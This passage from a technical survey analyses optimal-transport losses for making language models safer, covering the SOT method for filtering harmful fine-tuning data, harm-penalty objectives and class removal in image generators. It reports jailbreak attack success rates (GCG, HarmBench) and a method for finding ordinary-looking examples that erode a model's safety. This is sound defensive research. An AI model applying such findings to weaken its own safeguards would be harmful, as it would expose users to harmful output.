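$$\frac{\delta(v) + m}{n\,m} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\delta(v)}{n\,m},$$

because the differences sum to zero. Its total variation from a uniform distribution is at most $1/(nm)$. With 32,000 tokens and $m = 0.002$, that is 1.6 percent. The loss would then mostly pull the model toward giving every token the same probability, with a slight tilt toward tokens from preferred answers.

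Adding the transport loss nevertheless lowered the attack success rate in all 72 combinations of model, fine-tuning method and attack that Zhu, Bai and colleagues tested. They trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using four fine-tuning methods. They then ran six automated attacks from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used a classifier to label which attacks succeeded. With Llama 3.2 3B and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, the success rate of an attack that learns from earlier successful prompts fell from 25.8 to 16.9 percent. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a harmful suffix, fell only from 30.1 to 26.8 percent. The added loss did not further reduce general answer quality, as the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 13.6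 percent with DPO alone and 14.1 percent with the added loss.

Unlike the other studies of transport losses, this one includes a version with flat costs. Averaging the six attacks on Llama 3.2 3B gives these success rates:

| Loss added to DPO | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| none | 13.7% |
| token-frequency differences without transport | 11.5% |
| transport with every cost equal to 1 | 10.7% |
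| transport with embedding lengths | 10.3% |

About 87 percent of the improvement remains without the embeddings. Zhu, Bai and colleagues cite the last step as evidence that semantic relationships help, but the step is small, and embedding lengths carry little information about those relationships. Since the target is probably close to uniform, training toward an exactly uniform target would be a useful further control.

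They also tried replacing transport with KL divergence, which produced infinite values. They attribute this to the many tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that adding $m$ to construct the target gives the token most typical of rejected answers a probability of exactly zero.

### When the reference is unsafe

The earlier bound on the difference in average harm also limits how far the model's harm can fall below the reference's, so staying close to a harmful reference preserves most of its harm. If the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully 30 percent of the time, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1, and the penalty keeps the model within a $W_1$ distance of 0.05 from the reference, then the model's average harm on that request is at least 0.25. Tightening the penalty raises this minimum. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement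 learning starts, which developers have not finished making safe.

Selection among samples has the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten responses to a dangerous request, of which seven comply and three refuse. Let the distance be 0.1 between responses of the same kind and 0.6 between responses of different kinds. The average distance to the ten samples is 0.24 for a compliant response and 0.44 for a refusal. A refusal needs a reward advantage of more than $0.2\beta$ to be selected, because refusals are in the minority.

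Staying close to a safe reference does not guarantee safety when distance is measured between tokens. Suppose the reference follows "I will" with "not" 90 percent of the time and "now" 10 percent, and reinforcement learning reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is 1.76. If the two words are only 0.1 apart because they fit the same contexts, the transport distance is 0.08. It would be 0.72 if the same probability had moved to a word 0.9 away. A transport penalty that lets a model replace "cat" with "kitten" therefore also does little to stop it from turning a refusal into an offer of help, a change that a flawed reward model may encourage.

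## Combining attraction and repulsion

A repulsive loss has no target, and an attractive loss is only as good as its reference, so some designers use both. Let $P$ be the distribution that training can change, $S$ the safe reference, $H$ the harmful reference and $D$ a transport distance. The combined objective is to minimize

$$F(P) = (1-\lambda)\,D(P, S) - \lambda\,D(P, H),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of repulsion. The best $P$ depends heavily on whether $D$ is a metric or a squared distance.

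### With a metric, repulsion leaves the optimum in place

Let $D$ be $W_1$. The triangle inequality gives $W_1(P, H) \le W_1(P, S) + W_1(S, H)$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$F(P) \ge (1 - 2\lambda)\,W_1(P, S) - \lambda\,W_1(S, H).$$

The last term, including its minus sign, equals $F(S)$, so any other distribution $P$ is worse than $S$ by at least $(1-2\lambda)\,W_1(P, S)$. When $\lambda < \tfrac{1}{2}$, the safe reference $S$ is therefore the only optimum, as it would be without repulsion.

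The result is known from location theory, which studies where to build a facility that should be near some places and far from others. Plastria (1991), in *The Effects of Majority in Fermat-Weber Problems With Attraction and Repulsion*, proved that an attracting place with at least half of the total weight is an optimal site under any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The $W_1$ distance between distributions satisfies it. If a repelling place has more than half of the weight and the space is unbounded, the objective has no minimum.

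At $\lambda = ½$, scores can tie. If the harmful reference is at 0 on a line and the safe reference is at 1, every position $x$ beyond 1 scores $½(x-1) - ½x = -½$, the same as the safe reference.

The attractive term fixes the main fault of repulsion. In the earlier example, refusals were at distance 1 from the lock-picking instructions, and phishing emails were at distance 1.2 from the instructions and 1 from the refusals, so phishing scored better under repulsion alone. With refusals as the safe reference, a model that always refuses scores $-\lambda$ and one that always writes phishing emails scores $1 - 2.2\lambda$. Lower scores are better, so phishing wins only when $\lambda$ exceeds 5/6.

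Repulsion can still matter when training cannot reach $S$. Suppose the only available outputs are X, at distance 1.0 from the safe reference and 0.4 from the harmful one, and Y, at distances 1.1 and 1.5. X minimizes the attraction term alone. With $\lambda = 0.25$, Y minimizes the combined objective, scoring 0.45 against 0.65 for X. Y is almost as close to safe text as X and much farther from harmful text.

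This choice has a limited price. Suppose the closest distribution that training can reach is at distance $\delta$ from $S$. It is at least $W_1(S, H) - \delta$ from $H$, so its score is at most $\delta - \lambda\,W_1(S, H)$. The best reachable distribution $P^*$ scores no higher, and comparing this with the lower bound on $F$ gives

$$W_1(P^*, S) \le \frac{\delta}{1 - 2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the solution is at most twice as far from the safe reference as necessary. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it may be up to five times as far, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ there is no guarantee. The upper bound on average harm near a safe reference grows by the same factor.

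### With a squared distance, the optimum overshoots

Squared distances violate the triangle inequality, so the argument above fails. Take a single safe embedding $s$ and a single harmful embedding $r$, and look for the point $x$ that minimizes $(1-\lambda)\|x - s\|^2 - \lambda\|x - r\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = s + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\,(s - r).$$

The optimum lies beyond $s$, on the side away from $r$. It overshoots $s$ by half the distance between the references when $\lambda = 0.25$, and by 4.5 times that distance when $\lambda = 0.45$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the squared terms in $x$ cancel, and the objective decreases without bound as $x$ moves in the direction from $r$ to $s$.

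Mathematicians have studied the same problem for whole distributions. A Wasserstein barycenter is a distribution that minimizes a weighted sum of squared $W_2$ distances to several others, and a signed barycenter allows some of the weights to be negative. *Generalized Wasserstein Barycenters* (Tornabene, Veneroni and Savaré, 2024) proves that a minimizer exists whenever the weights have a positive sum, which here means $\lambda < 1/2$, and that it is unique if only one weight is positive. When the sum is negative, the objective has no lower bound. *The Signed Wasserstein Barycenter Problem* (Jacobs and Zhou, 2026) extends the existence result to a wide class of other ground costs.

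With one safe and one harmful reference, the problem is called metric extrapolation, because it continues the path from $H$ to $S$ past $S$. *Metric extrapolation in the Wasserstein space* (Gallouët, Natale and Todeschi, 2024) describes the size of the extension with a number $t$, which equals $(1-\lambda)/(1-2\lambda)$ in the notation used here. For single points, the paper's solution is the formula above. For distributions, the paper shows that the solution's $W_2$ distance from $S$ is at most $t - 1$ times the distance between the references, a bound that single points reach.

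The main language-model method uses the boundary case $\lambda = ½$. *Toland duality and particle approximations for signed Wasserstein barycenters* (Gallouët, Natale and Todeschi, 2026) shows that the objective is then bounded below only if every convex function has no larger an average under $S$ than under $H$. This condition forces the two references to have the same average embedding. Safe and harmful text would normally have different averages, in which case the objective has no minimum in an unrestricted space.

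Overshooting can also remove variety. Suppose the safe reference is split evenly between −1 and 1 on a line, and the harmful reference between −3 and 3. With $\lambda = 0.25$, matching the safe reference perfectly scores $0 - 0.25 \times 4 = -1$, but putting everything at 0 scores $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 9 = -1.5$, the lowest possible score. The harmful reference is more spread out than the safe one, so moving away from it concentrates the model's distribution. Pairing a broad collection of harmful text with safe examples from one narrow task could reduce variety in the same way.

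Embeddings scaled to length 1 cannot move infinitely far from the harmful reference, but they can move past the safe one. For example, suppose the harmful reference is at 0 degrees on a circle, the safe reference is at 60, and the objective uses cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the optimum is at 120 degrees, 60 degrees past the safe reference. Nobody has checked what the text there is like. Taking the square root of cosine distance makes it a metric, and the safe reference is optimal again.

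Both versions of the objective are harder to minimize than attraction alone. Transport cost is convex in $P$, so subtracting one leaves a difference of convex functions, and gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. Gallouët and colleagues found a hidden convexity in metric extrapolation, but it depends on points being able to move through space, so a method that only changes the probabilities of fixed texts cannot use it. Location theorists have exact algorithms for placing a single point. *Locating a Semi-Obnoxious Facility* (Wagner, Martínez-Legaz and Tammer, 2016) reduces that problem to a finite number of linear programs.

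### Safety Optimal Transport

The main test of a combined objective on language models is Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. It addresses a developer who wants to fine-tune a safety-trained model on a user's dataset that may contain harmful examples. Instead of training the model on a transport distance, SOT uses the distance to decide which of the user's examples to keep and how much weight to give them:

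1. Feed each prompt and response together to the safety-trained model, and record the last layer's hidden state at the final token.
2. Compute the cosine distance from each of the user's examples to 50 trusted examples of the same task, and to 5,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.
3. Give all of the user's examples equal weight.
4. Take 200 of the user's examples and run the Sinkhorn algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to find a smoothed plan to each reference. With $\lambda = 0.5$, adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower half the cost to the safe reference minus half the cost to the harmful one. Repeat this step 250 times.
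5. Keep the 80 percent of examples with the largest weights and fine-tune on them, multiplying each example's loss by a rescaled weight.

In the experiments, each user dataset had 5,000 examples, with 4,500 from an ordinary task and 500 from the red-team part of HH-RLHF, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. After fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 unseen prompts from the same red-team source. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, classified each response as harmful or not, and the harmfulness score is the share classified as harmful.

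The four tasks were SlimOrca (general instructions), AGNews (classifying news stories), and MetaMathQA and GSM8K (mathematics). The table includes DSIR, an older selection method that compares only short word sequences and favours examples whose sequences are common in the safe reference.

| Model and task | All data | Random 80% | DSIR | SOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SlimOrca | 0.426 | 0.360 | 0.235 | 0.197 |
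| Llama 3.1 8B, AGNews | 0.291 | 0.239 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.403 | 0.482 | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3 8B, SlimOrca | 0.649 | 0.635 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3 8B, AGNews | 0.626 | 0.644 | 0.300 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 8B, MetaMathQA | 0.670 | 0.671 | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.242 | 0.231 |

SOT had the lowest score in every row, and it also scored lower than six other methods that the table leaves out. It usually did little harm to task performance. On Llama 3.1, helpfulness ratings (out of 5) rose on the three tasks that had them, for example from 3.764 to 3.895 on SlimOrca, and accuracy on AGNews fell from 87.6 to 85.9 percent. On Qwen3, ratings fell on SlimOrca and MetaMathQA and rose on GSM8K.

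Most of the safety improvement does not require embeddings or a harmful reference, since DSIR uses neither and comes within 0.07 of SOT in every row. SOT's clearer advantage over DSIR is in usefulness. DSIR's accuracy on AGNews with Llama 3.1 was only 75.7 percent, and its rating on GSM8K with Qwen3 was 3.115, compared with 4.122 for SOT. However, DSIR selected its SlimOrca examples in 5 seconds, while SOT took 11 minutes.

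DSIR's success also suggests that the test was fairly easy. The harmful examples came from a different source than the task data, so a method could remove them by recognizing text that did not belong to the task. If a user's harmful examples looked like the rest of the dataset, they would be harder to remove.

### What each term contributed

Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SOT on SlimOrca with Llama 3.1 8B:

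| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All data, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Random 80% | 0.360 | 3.753 |
| Repulsion alone | 0.441 | 3.779 |
| Attraction alone | 0.224 | 3.780 |
| Both (SOT) | 0.197 | 3.895 |
| Both, equal weights after selection | 0.205 | 3.834 |
| Both, reweighting without discarding | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| Both, generic safe reference | 0.543 | 3.816 |
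| Both, different harmful reference | 0.194 | 3.836 |

They conclude that attraction and repulsion are "mutually indispensable". The evidence for attraction is strong. Without it, the score is 0.441, slightly worse than training on all the data and 0.081 worse than discarding a random fifth. The earlier argument about pooled harmful references predicts this failure, because distance from thousands of varied harmful texts barely distinguishes a harmful example from a harmless one. The filtering curves also show that the share of harmful examples caught by repulsion alone rises roughly linearly as the method discards more data, as it would with random discarding.

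The evidence that repulsion is necessary is much weaker. Adding it to attraction lowers the score from 0.224 to 0.197, a difference of 27 responses out of 1,000.

#### A gap of 27 responses

If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.018. The gap would then be 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 14 percent of the time. Both models answered prompts from the same test set, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be more precise. In that comparison, the gap would pass the usual 5 percent threshold if the models' verdicts differed on fewer than about 190 prompts.

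That calculation covers only the choice of prompts, but fine-tuning also adds randomness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. That range of 0.09 is more than three times the gap, though most cases varied less.

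The SOT results provide a rough gauge of the noise in these scores. Discarding a random fifth of the data leaves the share of harmful examples at about 10 percent, yet with Llama 3.1 it lowered the score by 0.066 on SlimOrca and raised it by 0.079 on GSM8K. The change was larger than 0.027 on all four tasks. Training on fewer examples may explain some of the change, but not why scores rose on one task and fell on another. With Qwen3 the changes were at most 0.018, so a gap of 0.027 would be more meaningful there.

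Judging one response per prompt adds further noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single response leads to the wrong verdict on a prompt's safety 7.6 percent of the time. Many of these errors would cancel in an average over 1,000 prompts, but a bias in the judge might not. Because DeepSeek-V3 was the only judge, we can't tell whether the gap would be the same with another.

The ablation is therefore consistent with a modest benefit from repulsion or with no benefit. Running both versions with several seeds on all four tasks would settle the question and take little compute.

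The filtering curves are better evidence for repulsion, and they need no judge because the researchers know which 500 examples are harmful. The combined method finds nearly all of them after discarding very little data, while attraction alone has to discard around 20 percent to catch most of them. SOT discards 20 percent, and at that level the two versions have removed nearly the same harmful examples, so only a small gap between the fine-tuned models should be expected. Repulsion might matter more for a developer who could discard only 10 percent.

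In individual examples, the two terms also lead to different errors. Attraction alone gave a high weight to a request to put a list of pornographic search terms in lower case, presumably because it had the format of an ordinary task. The combined method gave it a low weight. Repulsion alone gave a low weight to a refusal to reveal a singer's home address, an error expected of a distance that tracks topic. Adding attraction corrected it. Wang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so we cannot tell from them how common either error is.

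#### The generic safe reference

Replacing the 50 task examples with generic safe examples raised the score to 0.543, compared with 0.426 when using all the data. Wang and colleagues infer that the safe reference has to match the task. Changing the harmful reference made no real difference, and they infer that repulsion generalizes across kinds of harm. But this second result would also be expected if repulsion had very little effect.

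The generic reference may have failed because its examples came from BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful reference. Safe answers there often respond to dangerous questions, so in a space that mainly reflects topic, they may lie closer to the red-team examples than to general instructions. Attraction would then favour the harmful part of the user's data. If SOT discarded 1,000 ordinary examples and kept all 500 harmful ones, the harmful share would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent.

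On this account, the task-specific reference identifies what belongs to the task and removes harmful text because it does not belong. A developer could not rely on the reference when fine-tuning a model to moderate abusive messages, because harmful text is part of that task.

#### Reweighting and the value of λ

Nearly all of the effect comes from discarding examples, since giving the remaining examples equal weight raises the score only from 0.197 to 0.205. The formula for the final weights may explain why reweighting adds so little. It exponentiates the learned weights and divides by their sum. The learned weights sum to 1 over 5,000 examples, so the average is 0.0002, and an example with ten times that weight would end up with only about 0.2 percent more influence than an average one. The plotted weights average about 1, so the code may rescale the learned weights before exponentiating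 them, which would make the differences larger.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that 0.5 gave the best balance and that safety deteriorated quickly above it. This agrees with the theory, in which repulsion starts to outweigh attraction at 0.5. SOT can operate at this boundary because it only reweights a fixed set of examples and cannot follow the objective to infinity.

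### An overestimate in the repulsive term

SOT computes both the attraction and repulsion terms from the transport cost of the smoothed plan, which is an upper bound on the optimal transport distance. Repulsion requires a lower bound, so SOT can reduce its loss by increasing the approximation error in the harmful term without increasing the distance.

The smoothed plan minimizes its cost minus $\varepsilon$ times its entropy, so its cost exceeds the true cost by at most $\varepsilon$ times the difference in entropy between it and the minimum-cost plan. A plan's entropy is at least the larger of the entropies of the two distributions it connects and at most their sum, so the excess is at most $\varepsilon$ times the smaller of the two. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 200 equally weighted examples and 5,000 harmful references, this limit is $0.1 \times \log 200$, or about 0.53, which is often larger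 than the cosine distance between related texts.

The actual error depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with the differences in cost. Suppose a dataset exactly matches a harmful reference that is split evenly between two outputs, so the true distance is zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed cost is 0.00005 if the outputs are at cosine distance 1 from each other, but 0.019 if they are at distance 0.05. The second figure is about three quarters of the product plan's cost, 0.025. In five of the six encoders compared earlier, the standard deviation of cosine similarity was below 0.05. If similarities between the hidden states in SOT vary as little, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is strong smoothing.

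The dual lower bound from the Sinkhorn scaling factors would be a safer choice for the harmful term. It doesn't require solving a second transport problem, and increasing it would guarantee a larger true distance.

### Strong smoothing turns transport into a score for each example

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the smoothed plan approaches the product plan, as *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) shows, and the cost of moving each example approaches its average distance to the reference. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$, and let $\bar c_S(i)$ and $\bar c_H(i)$ be its average distances to the safe and harmful examples. The objective becomes

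$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,\bar c_S(i) - \lambda\,\bar c_H(i)\big].$$

The bracket is a fixed score that does not depend on any other example. Minimizing the sum completely would put all the weight on the example with the lowest score. Gradient descent from equal weights stops well before that, and on the full dataset it ranks the examples by score, so selecting the top 80 percent discards the 20 percent with the highest scores.

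With cosine distance and $\lambda = ½$, the score simplifies further. If $e_i$ is the embedding of example $i$ scaled to length 1, and $m_S$ and $m_H$ are the average embeddings of the references, the score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,e_i \cdot (m_S - m_H).$$

The method then ranks examples by how far they lie along the direction from the average harmful text to the average safe text. This requires only the two averages, with no Sinkhorn iterations. In this limit, SOT judges each example in isolation, which is what Wang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for doing.

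With weaker smoothing, the transport plan does affect which examples are selected. Matching the safe reference requires them to cover all 50 safe examples, whereas an average distance favours examples near the centre of the safe set. The ablation does not test ranking by average distance, so it cannot show whether this coverage matters.

Methods that score examples individually also perform well. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula: an example's cosine similarity to the average unsafe state minus its similarity to the average safe state. It uses states from the layer that most affects refusals to find ordinary-seeming examples that weaken a model's safety. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.5 to 39 percent, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring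 examples reduced it to zero.

Filtering realistic datasets with this score brought smaller gains. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on programming data, the share of harmful responses was 22 percent after filtering, compared with 28 percent after random removal. With medical questions, filtering lowered the share only from 29.25 to 28.75 percent.

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson had already shown why a harmful reference needs a safe one beside it. They compared examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on either the 100 examples most similar to a harmful reference or the 100 least similar, and measured how often it answered harmful requests.

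| Dataset and reference | Trained on most harmful-looking | Trained on least harmful-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With only a harmful reference, the examples farthest from it did more damage than the closest ones. Adding a second reference, made up of safe answers to the same harmful requests, corrected the ranking. Because the two references share their topics, subtracting one similarity from the other cancels much of the effect of topic. This pairing is a better design than SOT's, which takes its safe examples from the user's task and its harmful ones from an unrelated dataset.

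*Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) compared ways to find safety-damaging examples. The two-reference score was the strongest method that did not require training a selector, although the best trained selector beat it by 11 percent. The main version of the selection method in *Two to Tango* (2026) leaves out repulsion. It uses only safe references and keeps harmful examples for diagnosis and optional variants.

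Of these studies, only the SOT ablation measures how much the harmful reference adds once a good safe one is in place, and the gap there is 0.027. A more informative experiment would use paired references, as He and colleagues did, and rank the same data in three ways: by similarity to the safe answers alone, by similarity to the safe answers minus similarity to the harmful ones, and by a full transport plan. Comparing the first two rankings would show how much repulsion adds, and comparing the last two would show how much optimal transport adds.

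## Penalizing harmful outputs instead of maximizing distance from them

A designer who can score harm doesn't need a harmful reference. The objective can charge each output for its own harm and use transport only to limit how much the model changes. Let $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the existing model's output distribution for a prompt, $P$ the distribution after training, $h$ the harm function and $c$ the ground cost. The designer then minimizes

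$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] + k\,\mathrm{OT}_c(P_{\mathrm{ref}}, P),$$

where the positive number $k$ is the price of change.

### Each output moves separately

Let $\gamma(y, y')$ be the amount of probability that a transport plan moves from the old output $y$ to the new output $y'$. The amounts arriving at $y'$ add up to $P(y')$, so the average harm is $\sum_{y,y'} \gamma(y,y')\,h(y')$, and the whole objective becomes

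$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\; \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \gamma(y, y')\,\big[h(y') + k\,c(y, y')\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{y'}\gamma(y, y') = P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \ \text{for every } y.$$

The usual second constraint, on the amounts delivered, does not apply because $P$ is chosen during training. Each old output $y$ can therefore be treated separately, and the best plan sends all of its probability to whichever $y'$ has the smallest value of $h(y') + k\,c(y, y')$. This holds for any ground cost, even one that is not a metric.

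Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) give the same result for image generators in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, but they maximize a reward instead of minimizing a harm. Na and colleagues also subtract a transport cost from a reward in their objective for language models, but they measure the cost between next-token distributions, so the result does not carry over to whole responses.

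Suppose the existing model gives a harmful answer with $h = 1$. The transport cost from that answer is 0.3 to a safe explanation of the same subject and 0.9 to a flat refusal, both of which have $h = 0$.

| New output | Total at $k = 1$ | Total at $k = 2$ | Total at $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful answer (no change) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| safe explanation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| flat refusal | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

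With $k = 1$, the safe explanation replaces the harmful answer. Above $k = 1/0.3 \approx 3.33$, the cost of changing the answer exceeds the harm removed, so the answer stays harmful. The refusal is never optimal while the explanation is available.

However, a partly harmful answer can have the lowest total. A vaguer version of the harmful answer, with $h = 0.4$ and a cost of 0.1, has a total of $0.4 + 0.1k$, which is lower than the explanation's $0.3k$ when $k$ exceeds 2. The designer therefore needs $k$ below 2 to get the safe explanation.

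This objective avoids several faults of repulsive losses. A harmless output already has a total of zero, so it stays where it is, since moving it farther from harmful text cannot improve the objective. Lock-picking instructions do not turn into phishing emails, because the emails are equally harmful and the move adds transport cost. The objective also limits how far the model moves. The unchanged model scores $\mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]$, and the optimum can be no worse, so its transport cost is at most $\mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]/k$. If 5 percent of the outputs are fully harmful, the rest are harmless, and $k = 1$, the transport cost is at most 0.05.

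Weaknesses in the embeddings do less damage when the objective penalizes harm directly. In the earlier lock-picking example, a repulsive loss scored an unrelated insult better than a refusal because the refusal was closer to the harmful answer. With a harm penalty, that closeness makes the refusal easy to reach, and the harm score rules out the insult. Close pairs such as "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug", which weakened the earlier ceiling on harm, are easy to repair for the same reason. At a distance of 0.28, any $k$ below about 3.6 is enough to replace the dangerous instruction with the safe one.

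### What a KL limit does instead

If KL divergence takes the place of the transport cost, the best distribution is

$$P(y) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-h(y)/k}}{\sum_{v} P_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,e^{-h(v)/k}}.$$

Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its harm. Suppose the existing model gives the harmful answer 90 percent of the time, the refusal 9.9 percent and the safe explanation 0.1 percent.

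| Objective | Harmful answer | Safe explanation | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| existing model | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| harm plus KL, $k = 1$ | 76.8% | 0.2% | 23.0% |
| harm plus KL, $k = 0.1$ | 0.04% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| harm plus transport, $k = 1$ | 0% | 90.1% | 9.9% |

The two values of $k$ are in different units, so the rows do not show which limit is stricter, but they do show where the probability goes. Under KL, refusals remain 99 times as common as explanations at every $k$, because both have the same harm. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *WTF?!* that a KL limit preserves the old proportions among outputs with equal reward, while a transport limit can change them. Under a KL limit, an output that the reference never gives stays at zero probability, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires for its KL result that the reference cover every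 response the new model may use.

Staying close to what the original model produces can also be an advantage. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) discusses a generator of handwritten digits that is rewarded for brightness. Under a transport limit, each image moves the shortest distance that raises the reward, which turns the black background gray and leaves the digits no brighter. A KL limit prevents this because the original generator never draws gray backgrounds. But KL doesn't measure the distance between digits, so the generator can still raise brightness by producing more eights, which use more ink than ones.

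For text, the equivalent of a gray background would be a garbled sentence that is close to the harmful answer and gets a low harm score. To guard against this, the designer can add a fluency penalty, $-\eta \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')$ for some positive $\eta$, to $h$. The argument still holds because the penalty depends only on the new output. It heavily penalizes text that the old model would almost never write, but it also penalizes good explanations that the old model rarely gave.

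### Removing a class of images

Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, tested a close relative of this objective on image generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single pass. The goal was to stop a generator from producing one class of image, such as frogs. They first averaged the features of 512 frog pictures, using a pretrained network to compute the features. The forget region consists of all images whose features lie within a cosine distance $m$ of that average. For a given noise input, let $y$ be the old generator's image, $y'$ the new one's, and $d_f(y')$ the distance from $y'$ to the average frog. The cost is

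$$c(y, y') = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\big(m - d_f(y')\big) & \text{if } y' \text{ is in the forget region,}\\ \tau\,\|y - y'\|^2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with positive weights $\lambda$ and $\tau$. The harm charge replaces the charge for change inside the region, whereas the objective above adds the two. Outside the region the harm charge is zero, so the generator has no incentive to move an image farther from frogs than the boundary.

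Unbalanced transport replaces exact constraints with penalties. Choi and colleagues assume that the original training data is unavailable, so they use the old generator's output as the target. They need a penalty because matching that target exactly would bring the frogs back. Their penalty is a KL divergence. If frogs are a tenth of the images, dropping them and keeping everything else in proportion gives a divergence of only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Producing noise would give a far larger one, because the old generator almost never did so. The penalty therefore lets the frogs' share of probability go to other classes while discouraging images that belong to no class. A critic network estimates it during training.

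They removed automobiles, frogs and ships, one at a time, from two generators of small photographs, CTM and MeanFlow. They measured removal as the percentage drop in images that a separate classifier assigns to the unwanted class, and image quality as the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to real photographs of the other nine classes, where lower is better. FID is itself a transport cost, the squared $W_2$ distance between Gaussians fitted to the two sets of image features. The table shows averages over the three removed classes.

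| Method | CTM removal | CTM FID | MeanFlow removal | MeanFlow FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original generator | – | 4.6 | – | 8.0 |
| gradient ascent | 74.2% | 147.0 | 79.9% | 70.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 72.5% | 51.6 | 80.5% | 41.5 |
| SalUn | 60.8% | 42.0 | 75.8% | 32.7 |
| VDU | 51.2% | 57.1 | 51.9% | 57.9 |
| unbalanced transport | 85.5% | 7.0 | 92.4% | 19.5 |

Unbalanced transport's large advantage is in image quality. It had the best FID in five of the six individual cases but the highest removal in only three. The other methods were also at a disadvantage because Choi and colleagues had to adapt them from multi-step generators. On a larger generator, unbalanced transport removed 85.1 percent of goldfish and raised the FID from 11.6 to 20.2, while gradient ascent's FID was 79.9.

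The method is sensitive to the margin $m$ and to $\lambda$. For removing ships from CTM, the best $m$ was 0.34. At 0.30 or below, traces of ships remained, and at 0.40 or above, the method damaged neighbouring classes. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 5 worsened both removal and quality.

#### What would have to change for text

An image generator's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can follow the gradient of the cost. Sampled text has no such gradient, so a language-model version would need either reinforcement learning or a search over rewrites. The search would draw several rewrites of each old response and keep the one with the lowest $h(y') + k\,c(y, y')$ for the model to train on.

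The image method also needs no separate matching step, because the same noise produces both an old image and a new one. For text, the rewriting step could supply the pairs. Pairing each old response with its rewrite is a valid transport plan, so the average cost of the pairs is an upper bound on the optimal transport cost. A minimized transport term needs such a bound, and this one can be computed without Sinkhorn iterations.

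The forget region is the hardest part to adapt to text. Image features group pictures by subject, so pictures of frogs fall close together. Harmful answers cover many subjects, and each subject has harmless answers nearby, so a region around an average harmful text would include refusals and miss unusual harms. A text version would need a classifier instead of a region. It would also need much more complete removal, because an 85 percent reduction still leaves about one in seven of the original unwanted outputs.

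### Giving harmful states somewhere to go

Several language-model methods already specify a destination for harmful outputs or a score for harm, though none of those below combjust a harm score with a transport cost between whole responses. One of them, the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues described earlier, moves harmful states toward their average in the current training batch, as represented by the model being trained. The states therefore share a destination, but nobody chooses the text that the model produces from it. Simko and colleagues hope for uniform refusals or warnings, and acknowledge that the model may become incoherent if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

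The triplet loss stops pushing harmful states away once the required margin is met, and a comparison with RepBend, an earlier method, suggests why this limit matters. RepBend pushes harmful states away by Euclidean distance with no upper limit. Simko and colleagues note that its distance terms can diverge, so developers have to stop training at the right moment. On Llama 3 8B, RepBend lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 75.4 to 49.1 percent, while the triplet loss with simulated attacks kept it at 74.9 percent.

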